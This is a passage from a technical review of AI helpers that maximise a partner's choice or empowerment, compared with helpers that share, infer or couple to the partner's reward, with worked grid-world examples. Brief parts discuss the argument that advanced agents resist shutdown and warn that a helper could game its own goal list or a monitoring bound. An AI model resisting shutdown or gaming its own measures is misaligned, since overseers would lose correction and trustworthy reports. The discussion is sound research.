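- The person is Boltzmann-rational, with some positive $\beta$.
- Apart from a constant shift, every way of dividing a fixed total reward among the states is equally likely.
- From the start, every state has a positive probability of being visited eventually under some pair of policies.
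- The discount factor is close enough to 1.

Unlike Turner and colleagues' theorem, this one covers the helper's situation, because both sides of the inequality depend on the helper's policy as well as the person's. It gives a lower bound on the average reward. Quadrupling the effective empowerment $\mathcal{E}$ doubles this bound, but the average reward can still fall if it started well above the bound. For example, if $\beta = e$, the bound is $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. A helper that raised $\mathcal{E}$ from 0.01 to 0.04 would then raise the bound from 0.1 to 0.2, but the theorem would still allow the average reward to drop from 0.6 to 0.3. The bound is also lower for a more rational person with the same effective empowerment, since $\beta$ is in the denominator.

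The theorem does not extend to entropic choice in a noisy world, where the two measures can differ. Its assumption about rewards is again the uniform weighting, in which every state is equally likely to be the one wanted.

Even if help of this kind works well on average, it can systematically obstruct a group of goals. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which leaves a family with far fewer places to go on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant that stopped people from having children. Achieving a goal often means giving up alternatives, as when someone takes a job or finishes a journey. More choice is useful on the way to such a goal but conflicts with it at the end. The *Lunar Lander* copilot that hovered instead of landing is one example, and the dead-end grid that Franzmeyer and colleagues tested, which a later section describes, is another.

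### States are not goals

So far, every state has counted as a possible goal, but in most settings people want far fewer things than there are states. Suppose a helper has time to let a hotel guest out of the lobby through only one of two doors, which then locks behind the guest. One door leads to an empty ballroom of 60 squares. The other leads to a corridor of five squares with four one-square rooms off it: a restaurant, a toilet, a pharmacy and an exit to the street. The guest can reach every square behind either door within the look-ahead horizon. The helper doesn't know what the guest wants, but might reasonably list five possibilities: to eat, use the toilet, buy medicine, leave, or find somewhere quiet to sit.

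| | Ballroom | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Squares within reach (discrete choice) | 60 | 9 |
| Empowerment over the final square | 5.9 bits | 3.2 bits |
| Purposes served, out of five | 1 | 4 |

A helper that maximised either of the first two quantities would lock the guest in the ballroom. This would serve only one of the guest's five possible purposes, sitting quietly.

Thorstad uses a similar construction against the argument that advanced agents will resist being shut down. That argument relies on shutdown being a single state with no way out, which most reward functions give an agent reason to avoid. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. A sophisticated agent would presumably notice that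 these states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad argues that, in that case, counting states was never a good guide to what agents would do.

A helper that maximises choice is more exposed to this problem than the agents Thorstad has in mind. An agent with its own goal can recognise that nothing in Dreamland serves that goal. The helper only counts the available choices, so it cannot tell whether those in Dreamland, or in a ballroom, are of any use to the agent it is helping.

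### Capability and individual power

An alternative is to count goals instead of states. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure of this kind, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version from axioms. The helper receives a family of goals that a person might have, each of them a set of states in which the goal counts as attained. For every goal $g$ it computes the person's capability, the discounted probability that the person would attain $g$ if they pursued it:

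$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if the episode has ended outside } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(s',g)\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The expectation covers the next state $s'$ when the person acts as someone with goal $g$ would. If the person needs four certain steps to reach an apple and $\gamma_h$ is 0.9, the capability is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. If a closed door is in the way and will stay closed, it is zero. Individual power combines the capabilities into one number:

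$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits. (Both papers go on to combine the power of several people, which a later section takes up.)

The exponent $\zeta$ gives extra weight to goals a person can attain reliably. Under one axiom in the 2026 paper, a person gains power when capability moves from a goal they are less able to attain to one they are more able to attain, which requires $\zeta > 1$. Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$. In the slippery-floor example, suppose the goals are the four neighbouring cells and we look one step ahead without discounting. On a firm floor, a competent partner can reach whichever cell it wants, so its individual power is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. On the slippery floor, it reaches each cell with probability 1/4 whatever it does, so with $\zeta = 2$ its individual power is $\log_2(4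 \times 1/16) = -2$ bits. Individual power is therefore higher on the firm floor, whereas entropic choice was higher on the slippery one.

The measure also responds to limits on what a person can handle. Let a Boltzmann-rational person face a menu of $k$ actions, each of which attains a different goal. The capability for each goal is then $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, which falls as the menu grows, and individual power is greatest at about

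$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is about six options. The person's individual power is 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and −0.22 with fifty, whereas the logarithm of discrete choice keeps rising, reaching 5.6 bits at fifty. A helper that maximised individual power would therefore avoid overloading the person.

These advantages depend on information that the helpers of Franzmeyer and colleagues do not need. To measure capability, the helper needs a model of how the person would behave under each goal in the family, but watching the person reveals only how they behave under the goal they have. The 2025 paper assumes much of this model. It treats human behaviour as a mixture of habit and noisy calculation, and it supposes that the person expects the worst from the robot unless the robot has committed itself. This pessimism is meant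 to shape the robot's incentives rather than to be realistic. When the robot commits itself, for example by labelling its buttons, the person can plan and so has more power.

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid. The person's goal was to reach a green square behind a locked door that the person could not open. The robot did not know this goal, and its set of possible goals contained every open cell. The test used $\zeta = 2$ and discount factors of 0.99. Using tables of values, the robot first learned how a person would act for each goal and then learned a policy that increased the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way so that the person could pass.

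This shows that a helper can learn several useful steps in sequence from such a reward. It doesn't show that counting goals is better than counting states, since every open cell was a goal. For a competent person in a grid without noise, individual power then comes close to the logarithm of the number of cells within reach. A helper that maximised discrete choice with a long enough horizon would therefore have had much the same reason to open the door. The experiment also didn't compare this helper with any other kind. Heitzig and Potham consider single states too specific to serve as goals in more complex environments, partly because the measure would then change whenever someone described the world in finer detail.

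### Influence, revelation and attainment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how individual power relates to empowerment. The link between them is a third quantity, goal revelation: how much an observer who watches what happens could learn about which goal the person was pursuing. Write $G$ for the goal, $\xi$ for the sequence of states that follows and $\mathbf{A}$ for the person's actions. The main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

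$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}$$

The leftmost term, $B$, is a lower bound on goal revelation that increases with individual power. If people usually get what they pursue, an observer can infer the goal from the outcome, so high attainment implies high revelation. Goal revelation, the next term, cannot exceed the directed information from actions to outcomes, because a goal affects the world only through what the person does. Empowerment is the upper bound because it is the most directed information that any behaviour could produce.

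The lower bound comes from Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain an observer can remain if their guesses are usually right. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and the person attains whichever they pursue 90% of the time. An observer who guesses the goal from the outcome is wrong at most 10% of the time. At most 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the outcome reveals at least 0.53 bits about the goal. This step requires that all goals are equally likely beforehand and that no outcome satisfies two of them.

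High attainment therefore guarantees high empowerment, but empowerment can also be high when the person cannot attain any goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with a robot that can operate an interface in one of two ways. In the first, the person has a board of seven switches and can flip one or none per step, but cannot move towards any goal. In the second, the switches are frozen and the person can attain any of four goals. Over three steps, the switches allow $8^3 = 512$ sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. The goals allow 13, or 3.70 bits, since the person can attain one of four goals at one of three times or attain none. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, where every capability is zero. Adding more switches or steps widens the gap in empowerment without limit.

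The measures of choice would also go wrong here, by rating the board above the useful interface. After three steps, the board can be in 64 arrangements, whereas the useful interface has five possible end states. Immediate choice, which is measured by entropy, would be at its maximum for a Boltzmann-rational person using the board, as it would be for one facing a door that never opens. It would be lower with the useful interface, because the same person would mostly press for the goal they wanted.

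Their other construction preserves the information that outcomes carry about a person's goal but stops the person from reaching it. An interface has two buttons, one for each of two goals, and works 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing useful. The wires are then swapped, so that a person who pursues either goal gets the other. An observer can still infer the person's goal from the outcome, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person's capability falls from 0.9 to zero for both goals. Discrete and entropic choice also stay the same, because swapping two destinations changes neither how many there are nor how likely each is.

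This result assumes that the person's behaviour does not change. Someone who noticed the exchange could press the other button and recover everything they had lost. The result therefore matters most when a person gets only one attempt or the wiring keeps changing, and less when a partner trains for a long time with the same helper.

Both constructions are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments without either flaw. Each environment had 50 states. In every state, a perfectly rational person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The chain held in all 50,000 states. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation, and the floor, which is the guaranteed minimum for goal revelation, was 0.274 bits. The state with the most goal revelation also had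 the most empowerment in 57.8% of environments, and it had the highest floor in 41.8%.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues liken this to a coin flip, but with 50 states to choose from, random picks would agree only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also mostly small. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the rank correlation between empowerment and the floor within an environment was 0.58. So when every outcome is a goal and the interface works, more influence usually goes with more attainment, which is roughly what the case for maximising choice depends on. But these conditions exclude the ballroom and the switchboard in advance, and agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew.

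A separate result could help people check on an assistant already in use. It requires records of how often people attained the goal they were pursuing and how many of the listed goals a typical outcome satisfied, whether or not the person was pursuing them. Suppose there are four goals, outcomes satisfy one of them on average, and people succeed 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Goal revelation is then at least 0.96 bits out of a possible 2. The bound also works for goals that overlap. It needs careful reading, because an assistant that always thwarted people would also score above zero, with at least 0.42 bits in this example. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the bound to monitor assistants but advise against training on it, because a system rewarded on its own measurement would corrupt that measurement.

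### Choosing the goal family

Measures based on goals favour the corridor over the ballroom only if someone supplies a good list of goals. With the five purposes as goals, the hotel guest has 0 bits of individual power in the ballroom and 2 bits in the corridor. With every square as a goal, the guest has 5.9 bits in the ballroom and 3.2 in the corridor, so the measure favours the ballroom again. A defender of choice can therefore reply that both approaches need somebody to decide which differences between outcomes matter, either by listing goals or by grouping states before counting them. If the helper treated all the squares of the ballroom as one place and left the rest of the building ungrouped, discrete choice would also favour the corridor.

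The reply is fair, and the axioms do little to settle the matter. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal. This rules out some bad lists, but it permits both the 69 squares and the five purposes with a few vague additions. Under their axiom of neutrality, the labels of goals make no difference, so splitting one goal into several can raise the measured power. If the designer replaced "eat" with ten goals, one for each dish on the restaurant's menu, the corridor would serve 13 goals instead of 4 and the guest's power there would rise from 2 to 3.7 bits, though nothing in the building had changed.

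Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of goals from large language models' general knowledge of human goals, which would avoid collecting data on any particular person. They also warn that training could produce "convenient" goal sets that overstate a system's performance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly worry that a robot rewarded for capability could game the choice of its own goal family. They do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is by itself a safe objective for an AI system. The two constructions explain their caution about empowerment and revelation. The weak points of individual power are the list and the model of how people pursue the goals on it.

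Another possibility, suggested by Heitzig and Potham, is to replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely the person is to have each one, and to update the weights as the helper watches. The helper widens options in general if the weights stay fixed, but infers the person's goal and helps with that if they change quickly. Weighting goals by likelihood would handle the ballroom example, since hardly any guest wants to stand on a particular square. But a helper that updated the weights too readily could again settle on a wrong goal and obstruct the right one, as the inferring helper did with its blocks.

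## Compared with helpers that share the partner's reward

A designer who knows the partner's goal does not need a stand-in for it and can give the helper the partner's own reward. In the door grid, the helper would then also receive a reward of 1 when the partner ate the apple. Such a helper maximises the partner's expected return. Franzmeyer and colleagues call it "supervised" and compare their own helper with it.

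If training finds the best policy for a shared-reward helper, the partner's return is as high as any helper could make it, because training maximises exactly that return. A helper that maximises choice can match this return where the situations that offer the most choice are also the most rewarding, but it cannot exceed it. So if a choice-maximising helper clearly wins an experiment, either the shared-reward helper's reward differed from the score that the experimenters used, or its training stopped short of the best policy.

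Outside a simulation, a designer rarely has the partner's reward to hand over. Several researchers have looked for a substitute.

### Inferring the partner's reward

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that have a task of their own but also give weight to another agent's reward. The agent watches the partner's moves, infers a reward function that would explain them, and learns from a blend:

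$$r = b\,r_{\text{own}} + (1-b)\,\hat r^{P}$$

Here $\hat r^P$ is the inferred reward and $b$, between 0 and 1, is the agent's selfishness. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues fixed their caring coefficients in advance, whereas $b$ changes with the situation. For each action, the agent considers the state that follows and estimates the best return that each of the two agents could get from there. It subtracts its own figure from the partner's and divides the difference by the largest gap that any of its actions could have produced. The result, $\rho$, should lie between −1 and 1, and it determines the selfishness:

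$$b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\rho}}$$

where $c$ sets how sharply $b$ responds. If an action would leave the partner much worse off than the agent, $\rho$ is negative and the partner's reward gets more weight.

In a version of Pac-Man, the agent controlled Pac-Man and the partner was a ghost that usually chased it. With $c = 1$, selfishness averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pac-Man killed. With accurate predictions of the next state, selfishness could not have exceeded 0.73, so some of the predictions were presumably poor. The sympathetic Pac-Man harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one did. It also won more games and earned more reward, even though only the selfish Pac-Man was trained purely to earn that reward. Senadeera and colleagues speculate that always avoiding the ghost is a simpler policy to learn than avoiding it only when it is dangerous.

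They also tested a door problem. Each agent collected pellets of its own colour, and only the learning agent could open a door, at a cost of 1. In one layout the partner started locked in behind the door. In another it could move about freely, but one of its pellets lay on the far side. A selfish agent had no reason to open the door in either layout. The sympathetic agent opened it in both, though less often when only a pellet was at stake. With $c = 1$, the agent had learned these values:

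| | Partner locked in | One pellet behind the door |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's inferred reward for the door | 10.8 | −2.3 |
| Partner's inferred reward for its own pellet | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Agent's selfishness when opening the door | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The partner sought pellets in both layouts, but the inferred rewards were very different. In the layout where the partner was locked in, it could get no pellets until the door opened, and the inference assigned a reward to opening the door itself. Before counting any pellets, the agent's blended reward for opening the door was $0.29 \times (-1) + 0.71 \times 10.8 \approx 7.4$ in that layout. In the other layout it was $0.57 \times (-1) + 0.43 \times (-2.3) \approx -1.6$, so only the pellets that the partner collected later could make opening the door worthwhile.

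Opening the door would have increased the number of cells the partner could reach in both layouts, provided the partner was near enough. Senadeera and colleagues discuss the choice-maximising helper only to point out that their agent has its own goals, and they did not test the two side by side. Their method assumes that the partner's reward depends on the same features as the agent's, such as pellets, the door and the number of steps, so it would miss a goal that involved anything else.

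### Coupling to the partner's inner state

Animals regulate internal quantities such as energy around a set point, a process known as homeostasis. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, built agents that do the same. Each has a "drive" $D$, which grows as its energy departs from the set point, and its reward is proportional to the reduction in this drive:

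$$r_{t+1} = k\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Their simplest test imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it at each step, while its partner can only wait. Either agent's energy falls from high to low with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays low until that agent gets food. In some conditions the agent with the food could observe the partner's energy. In others its drive included the partner's:

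$$D = D_{\text{own}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Agents that were neither coupled to their partner nor able to observe its energy rarely passed any food, and observation alone made little difference. Coupled agents kept both themselves and their partner supplied. Those that could not observe the partner passed food indiscriminately, while those that could were more selective, passing it when the partner's energy was low.

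Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, give the figures that explain this pattern. Low energy adds $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ to an agent's drive. Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. If the agent passes the food instead of eating it, its own energy may drop, for an expected loss of $0.1 \times 2.94 \approx 0.29$. Without coupling, nothing offsets this loss, even if the agent observes the partner's need. With coupling, the partner's recovery is worth $0.5 \times 2.94 \approx 1.47$ to the agent.

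It is not very surprising that observation alone failed, because an agent whose reward does not depend on its partner has no reason to give up food, however much it knows, unless feeding the partner also benefits the agent. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the result with a small hand-specified controller that plans ahead instead of learning. The partner's death did not end the episode in this version, which removed one possible selfish motive for helping.

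Food was at one end of a corridor and the partner was at the other. Agents without coupling never helped, even when they had access to the partner's energy level. Coupled agents fetched the food, carried it across and gave it to the partner in every run. Helping lowered the helper's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raised the partner's from 0.02 to 0.27. When Sanyal fed an incorrect value for the partner's energy into the coupling, the agents stopped helping.

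Sanyal cautions that the test does not rule out observation leading to helping in a richer system, because without coupling, the partner's state cannot affect this controller's decisions. Coupling was not sufficient either, because the agent did not rescue the partner in time at any coupling strength tested when staying alive and moving took more energy.

A choice-maximising helper is coupled to its partner in much the same sense. It also observes the partner, but it helps because the partner's situation enters its reward. Unlike choice maximisation, homeostatic coupling requires the designer to know that a certain level of energy is good for the partner, which is reasonable for needs that every partner has. A homeostatically coupled agent would feed a hungry partner, but it would have no reason to open a door for one that merely wanted to be in the next room.

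Real helpers cannot read a partner's energy directly. In the 2025 experiments, each agent displayed an "expression", five numbers that a fixed neural network generated from its energy. An agent learned to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to its partner. In a corridor like Sanyal's, pairs survived for roughly 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average when the agent was coupled and also observed the partner, and for about 350 when it only observed. The decoder works on the partner because both agents produce expressions in the same way, but a machine that helps a person has no similar body from which to learn what a human expression means.

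Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, relies on resemblance more heavily. Hewson defines kindness as the motivation to maximise the rewards of all known individuals. In simplified notation, an AI system would choose its actions to maximise

$$\sum_{j}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,R^{j}(a^{j}_{k})\right]$$

where $R^j$ is the reward function of individual $j$ and $a^j_k$ is that individual's action at step $k$. The proposal is for language models. A model would swap the names in a conversation, predict how the other person would respond, and learn from the reward that it predicts this person would receive. Because the model cannot observe anyone's rewards, it assumes that other people's rewards and policies resemble its own.

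Hewson names maximising another agent's possible states as one of the few earlier definitions of altruism that could scale, and offers kindness as an alternative. Kindness assumes that the partner's rewards resemble the helper's, which would fail in the door grid, where only the partner has any use for the apple. Hewson reports no experiments and acknowledges that the paper does not work out how to infer other people's reward functions. A measure of choice is meant to make that inference unnecessary.

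### Foraging and resource allocation

None of these four projects tested its design against a helper that maximises choice. Franzmeyer and colleagues made that comparison, giving the rival helper the partner's true reward. They used three settings besides the grids with doors and dead ends, which the next section covers.

In level-based foraging, a common test of cooperation, the partner can collect an apple only while the helper stands on another side of it. The helper that maximised the partner's immediate choice did almost as well as the shared-reward helper, and better than a helper that moved at random and one that learned only to explore. The exploring helper is a useful comparison because an agent that roams widely will sometimes stand on the right side of an apple by accident.

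The choice-maximising helper's reward does not include the apple, but the helper plausibly learns to go there because ending the partner's wait raises the entropy of the partner's policy. A partner waiting beside an apple has one clearly best course, which is to stay and keep trying to collect it, so its policy has low entropy. Once the helper takes up the other side and the apple is gone, the partner may have several equally good directions to go, and the entropy rises.

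Franzmeyer and colleagues checked whether immediate choice is in fact higher when the partner is doing well. They compared a scenario in which the partner had little success with one in which it had more, and expressed immediate choice as a percentage of its maximum:

| Game | Partner doing badly | Partner doing well |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 19.1% | 55.3% |
| Tag | 26.9% | 56.7% |

Immediate choice was nearly three times as high in the successful foraging scenario and about twice as high in the successful tag scenario. This supports using it as a reward, since a helper trained to increase a quantity that falls when the partner succeeds would do harm. But the comparison covers only two scenarios per game, and an association between averages does not guarantee that every act that raises choice also raises reward. For example, in the corridor described earlier, the partner's entropy was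 lowest right beside its goal.

The tag figures may also not show that immediate choice usually goes with safety. In the unsuccessful scenario, pursuers caught the partner 7.55 times per episode, the same as in the main experiment without helpers. Franzmeyer and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the successful scenario. If it came from helpers trained to raise immediate choice, we would expect immediate choice to be high there whether or not it usually goes with safety. A cleaner check would vary the partner's success in some other way, such as slowing the pursuers, and then measure immediate choice.

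The third setting involved allocating resources and was scored by failure rate. A random helper failed 33.6% of the time, the shared-reward helper 8.1%, and the choice-maximising helpers between 7.1% and 8.2%.

The best choice-maximising helper was one percentage point ahead of the shared-reward helper, but this is better read as a tie. Even if the trials were independent, a gap that small would need about 5,400 trials per helper to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Differences between training runs would make the comparison even less certain.

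In foraging and resource allocation, the helper lost little by not knowing the partner's goal. Both results are consistent with the principle that a choice-maximising helper can at best match a helper trained well on the true reward.

### The tag result

In tag, pursuers chase the partner and a team of helpers can get in their way. The partner loses reward when a pursuer catches it, and so does a helper that shares its reward. The choice-maximising helpers were rewarded for the partner's immediate choice and received a small penalty for leaving the arena. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore tested shared-reward helpers both with and without this penalty:

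| Helpers | Captures per episode | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.55 | – |
| Shared reward | 6.94 | 8% |
| Shared reward and boundary penalty | 6.80 | 10% |
| Choice and boundary penalty | 2.87 | 62% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, and the gap is large. This gap seems at first to contradict the principle that no helper can do better than one that shares the partner's reward.

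Training explains the apparent contradiction, because the shared-reward team did not learn the best policies available to it. Both teams of helpers had the same task, so the shared-reward team could in principle have learned the policies that the choice-maximising team found. If each capture costs 1, those policies would have earned it about −2.87 per episode, but the ones it learned earned −6.80. (Discounting complicates the comparison a little because it gives early captures more weight.) Judged by its own reward, the shared-reward team had hardly learned to help. Similarly, the sympathetic Pac-Man outscored the selfish one on a reward that the selfish one was trained to maximise.

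Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the difference came from how often each helper is rewarded. A shared-reward helper gets a signal only when a pursuer catches the partner, so its signal is sparse. Immediate choice has a value at every step, which makes the signal dense. If a helper moves in front of a pursuer, the partner's policy may immediately become less constrained, which raises the choice-maximising helper's reward. A shared-reward helper receives nothing at that moment and benefits only if the move prevents a capture some steps later.

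This explanation is plausible, but it concerns how quickly a helper learns and gives no reason to think that choice is a better goal. A helper can be slow to learn from its partner's reward even when that reward correctly reflects what the partner wants.

The reward is also "sparse" only in a relative sense. An untrained team would see seven or eight captures in a typical episode, far more feedback than a single reward at the end of a long task. Noise may be the greater difficulty. If captures happened at random with an average of 7.55 per episode, the standard deviation would be about 2.7. If a helper then picked up a habit that prevented one capture in every ten episodes, detecting the improvement at two standard errors from episode totals alone would take about 6,000 episodes with the habit and 6,000 without it. Learning algorithms do better by linking each capture to the moves just before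 it, but each helper also has to separate the effects of its own moves from the effects of its teammates' moves.

### What denser rewards do and do not explain

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as well known that frequent rewards make learning easier, and give this as one reason to let agents reward each other. Gifting is a form of reward sharing in which the giver decides when to share. In principle, a partner could use it to reward a helper for a useful act without the designer having to specify the partner's goal.

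Their experiment had ten agents collecting apples from a common field. Apples grew back only where some remained nearby, so an area that the agents stripped bare stayed bare for the rest of the episode. Any agent could fire a "gifting beam" that divided a reward of 1 among the agents it reached. Lupu and Precup tried three rules:

- The giver lost as much reward as it gave.
- The giver could spend a free budget of 40 per episode.
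- The giver's budget started at zero and grew by 1 for every two apples it collected.

Without gifting, the agents overharvested from roughly episode 1,500 to episode 3,500 before they recovered. Agents that gave gifts out of their own reward had only a brief dip and reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. Agents with either kind of budget did no better than agents without gifts.

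These results complicate the explanation of the tag result in two ways. First, free gifts added to the available rewards but did not speed up learning, so a reward's usefulness depends on what an agent can infer from it as well as how often it comes. Second, a comparison that stops early can mislead. At episode 2,500, agents without gifts seemed much worse at managing the field, but they had largely caught up a few thousand episodes later.

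### The missing controls

One control for tag would be to train the shared-reward helpers for much longer. If captures kept falling towards 2.87 or below, the original gap would have been due to slower learning. If they levelled off near 6.80, the helpers would be stuck, and longer training would not be a practical fix even though a better policy existed.

A more informative control would be a dense version of the shared reward. The transformation that makes rewards ambiguous for an observer is useful here. Choose any bounded function $h$ of the state and give the helper

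$$r^{P}_{t} + \gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)$$

at each step $t$, where $r^{P}_{t}$ is the partner's reward. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for one:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big] = -h(s_0)$$

The helper cannot change the starting state, so the policies that were best before are still best. But the helper now gets feedback at every step. For example, let $h$ be the distance between the partner and the nearest pursuer, and $\gamma$ be 0.95. A helper that drives the pursuer from 2 units away to 5 receives $0.95 \times 5 - 2 = 2.75$. If it then lets the pursuer return, it receives $0.95 \times 2 - 5 = -3.1$, so it gains nothing by repeating the cycle.

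The function $h$ could also be the partner's immediate choice. Shared-reward helpers would then receive much the same step-by-step information as the choice-maximising team, but their only real objective would still be to prevent captures. If captures fell to 2.87 or fewer, the sparse signal would be enough to explain the original result. If captures stayed near 6.80, the explanation would need revising, perhaps because helpers learn something from the size of $h$ in each state that they do not learn from changes in $h$.

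The original experiment also confounds the density of the reward with the information it carries. The choice-maximising helpers' reward came from networks that already encoded what the partner had learned about danger, while the shared-reward helpers had to learn which situations were dangerous from captures alone. Setting $h$ to the partner's own estimate of its future reward would give the shared-reward helpers similar knowledge, while setting it to a plain distance would give them a dense signal without that knowledge. Comparing the two would show how much of the advantage came from the partner's earlier training.

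A designer could also add choice directly to the shared reward, without the cancelling terms, but this changes the objective, so the weight matters. In the *Lunar Lander* study by Du and colleagues, adding an empowerment bonus to the task reward helped human players, but weighting it too heavily made the copilot hover. One way to avoid this would be to train helpers on choice first and switch to the partner's reward once they had learned the basics. In tag, the shared-reward helpers would start from policies that already keep captures below three per episode.

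No one appears to have published a replication of the tag experiment. Yang and colleagues group choice with empowerment as objectives that do not depend on a goal, but their tests use grids with a bystander. The nearest comparisons come from two studies described earlier, both of empowerment. Du and colleagues' empowerment helper was slower than one that knew the goal, whereas Myers and colleagues' did better than one that had to infer the reward. Both results are consistent with the idea that knowing the goal is an advantage, but that a helper can lose it by learning slowly or inferring the wrong reward.

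## When the helper fails or blocks its partner

In foraging and resource allocation, a helper lost little by not knowing its partner's goal. It lost much more in two small grids, where Franzmeyer and colleagues varied how far ahead the choice-maximising helper looked and how heavily it discounted the future. At some settings the helper did nothing useful, and at others it stood between the partner and its apple.

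### The door and the dead end

The first grid has a door and a switch that only the helper can work. If the helper never stands on the switch, the partner is no better off than it would be alone. In the second grid, the apple lies at the end of a corridor that the helper can block. There is no switch, so the best the helper can do is keep out of the way. A helper that fails to do this leaves the partner worse off than if it had no helper.

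Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the helper with look-ahead horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. With a horizon of one step, the helper left the door shut at a discount factor of 0.1 and blocked the corridor at 0.7, so neither value worked in both grids. With a horizon of 12, it opened the door and left the corridor free at either value.

The shared-reward helper always succeeded. It never computes choice, so it has no look-ahead horizon to set. In grids this small, the partner soon reaches the apple by chance, which gives the helper enough feedback to learn from. Infrequent rewards may have held back the shared-reward team in tag, but they were not a problem here.

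Training both agents together from scratch, instead of freezing the partner's policy, changed none of the outcomes. A partner that is still learning can adapt to the helper, but it cannot get past one that fills the corridor.

### Why the door stayed shut

With a one-step horizon, an open door adds a cell to the partner's count only while the partner stands beside it. If the partner is three steps from the door, a helper with a discount factor of 0.7 values that extra cell at $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$, and a helper with a discount factor of 0.1 values it at 0.001.

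The helper receives no penalty for standing on the switch, so a perfect maximiser would go there even for a gain of 0.001. A helper that learns from experience has to detect that gain first. The partner's count changes by one or two whenever the partner walks up to a wall, which can easily hide a gain of 0.001. If this is what happened, the helper's objective favoured opening the door but the helper failed to learn this, so longer training might have solved the problem.

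A longer horizon makes the gain much easier to find. If all ten cells beyond a door lie within the horizon, the partner's count rises by ten as soon as the helper steps on the switch, even if the partner is on the far side of its own room.

### Why the helper blocked the corridor

Blocking has a different cause, which a simplified model can show. Suppose the partner is in a room of 17 cells, with a corridor of three cells leading off it and the apple in the last one. The partner can move in four directions or stand still, so it has five options at each step in the room (ignoring the walls). It has three options in each of the first two corridor cells, where it can go forward, go back or stay. At the end it has two. Let it walk straight to the apple and stay there, and let the helper maximise discrete choice with a horizon of one step and a discount factor of 0.7. If the helper keeps the partner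 in the room, its discounted total is

$$\frac{5}{1-0.7} \approx 16.7$$

If it lets the partner through, the total is

$$5 + 0.7\times 3 + 0.7^2\times 3 + 0.7^3\times\frac{2}{1-0.7} \approx 10.9$$

so blocking pays. Now let the horizon cover the whole grid. The partner can reach 20 cells from anywhere when the corridor is free, and 17 when the helper blocks it:

| Look-ahead horizon | Total if the helper blocks | Total if it stands aside |
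|---|---|---|
| One step | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| Whole grid | 56.7 | 66.7 |

With the long horizon, the partner can walk down the corridor without lowering its count, because it can always walk back. Its count drops only when the helper is in the corridor, so the helper does better by standing aside.

This model ignores the time the helper needs to reach the corridor, and it lets a blocked partner wander in the open. A partner trying to reach the apple would probably wait at the entrance, where the helper takes away one of its five options. But four options at every step still give a total of 13.3, more than 10.9.

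In this model, a slightly longer horizon may not stop the helper from blocking. With a horizon of three steps, a partner at the end of the corridor can reach four cells, three in the corridor and the first one in the room. From the middle of the room, it can reach most of the 17. Going to the end of the corridor therefore reduces the partner's choices more than it does with a one-step horizon, which gives the helper more reason to block. Standing aside is better for the helper only when the horizon reaches from the apple back across nearly all of the room.

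The helper with a low discount factor left the corridor free even with a short horizon, but this is a weak argument for choosing a low discount factor. In the model, blocking is still slightly better at 0.1, with a total of 5.56 against 5.33. A real helper, however, has to set off before the partner enters the corridor. If it must do so four steps in advance, the two options that the partner will lose on entering are worth 0.48 to a helper with a discount factor of 0.7, and 0.0002 to one with a discount factor of 0.1. The helper with the low discount factor probably left the corridor free because it had almost nothing to learn from, which is also why it left the door shut.

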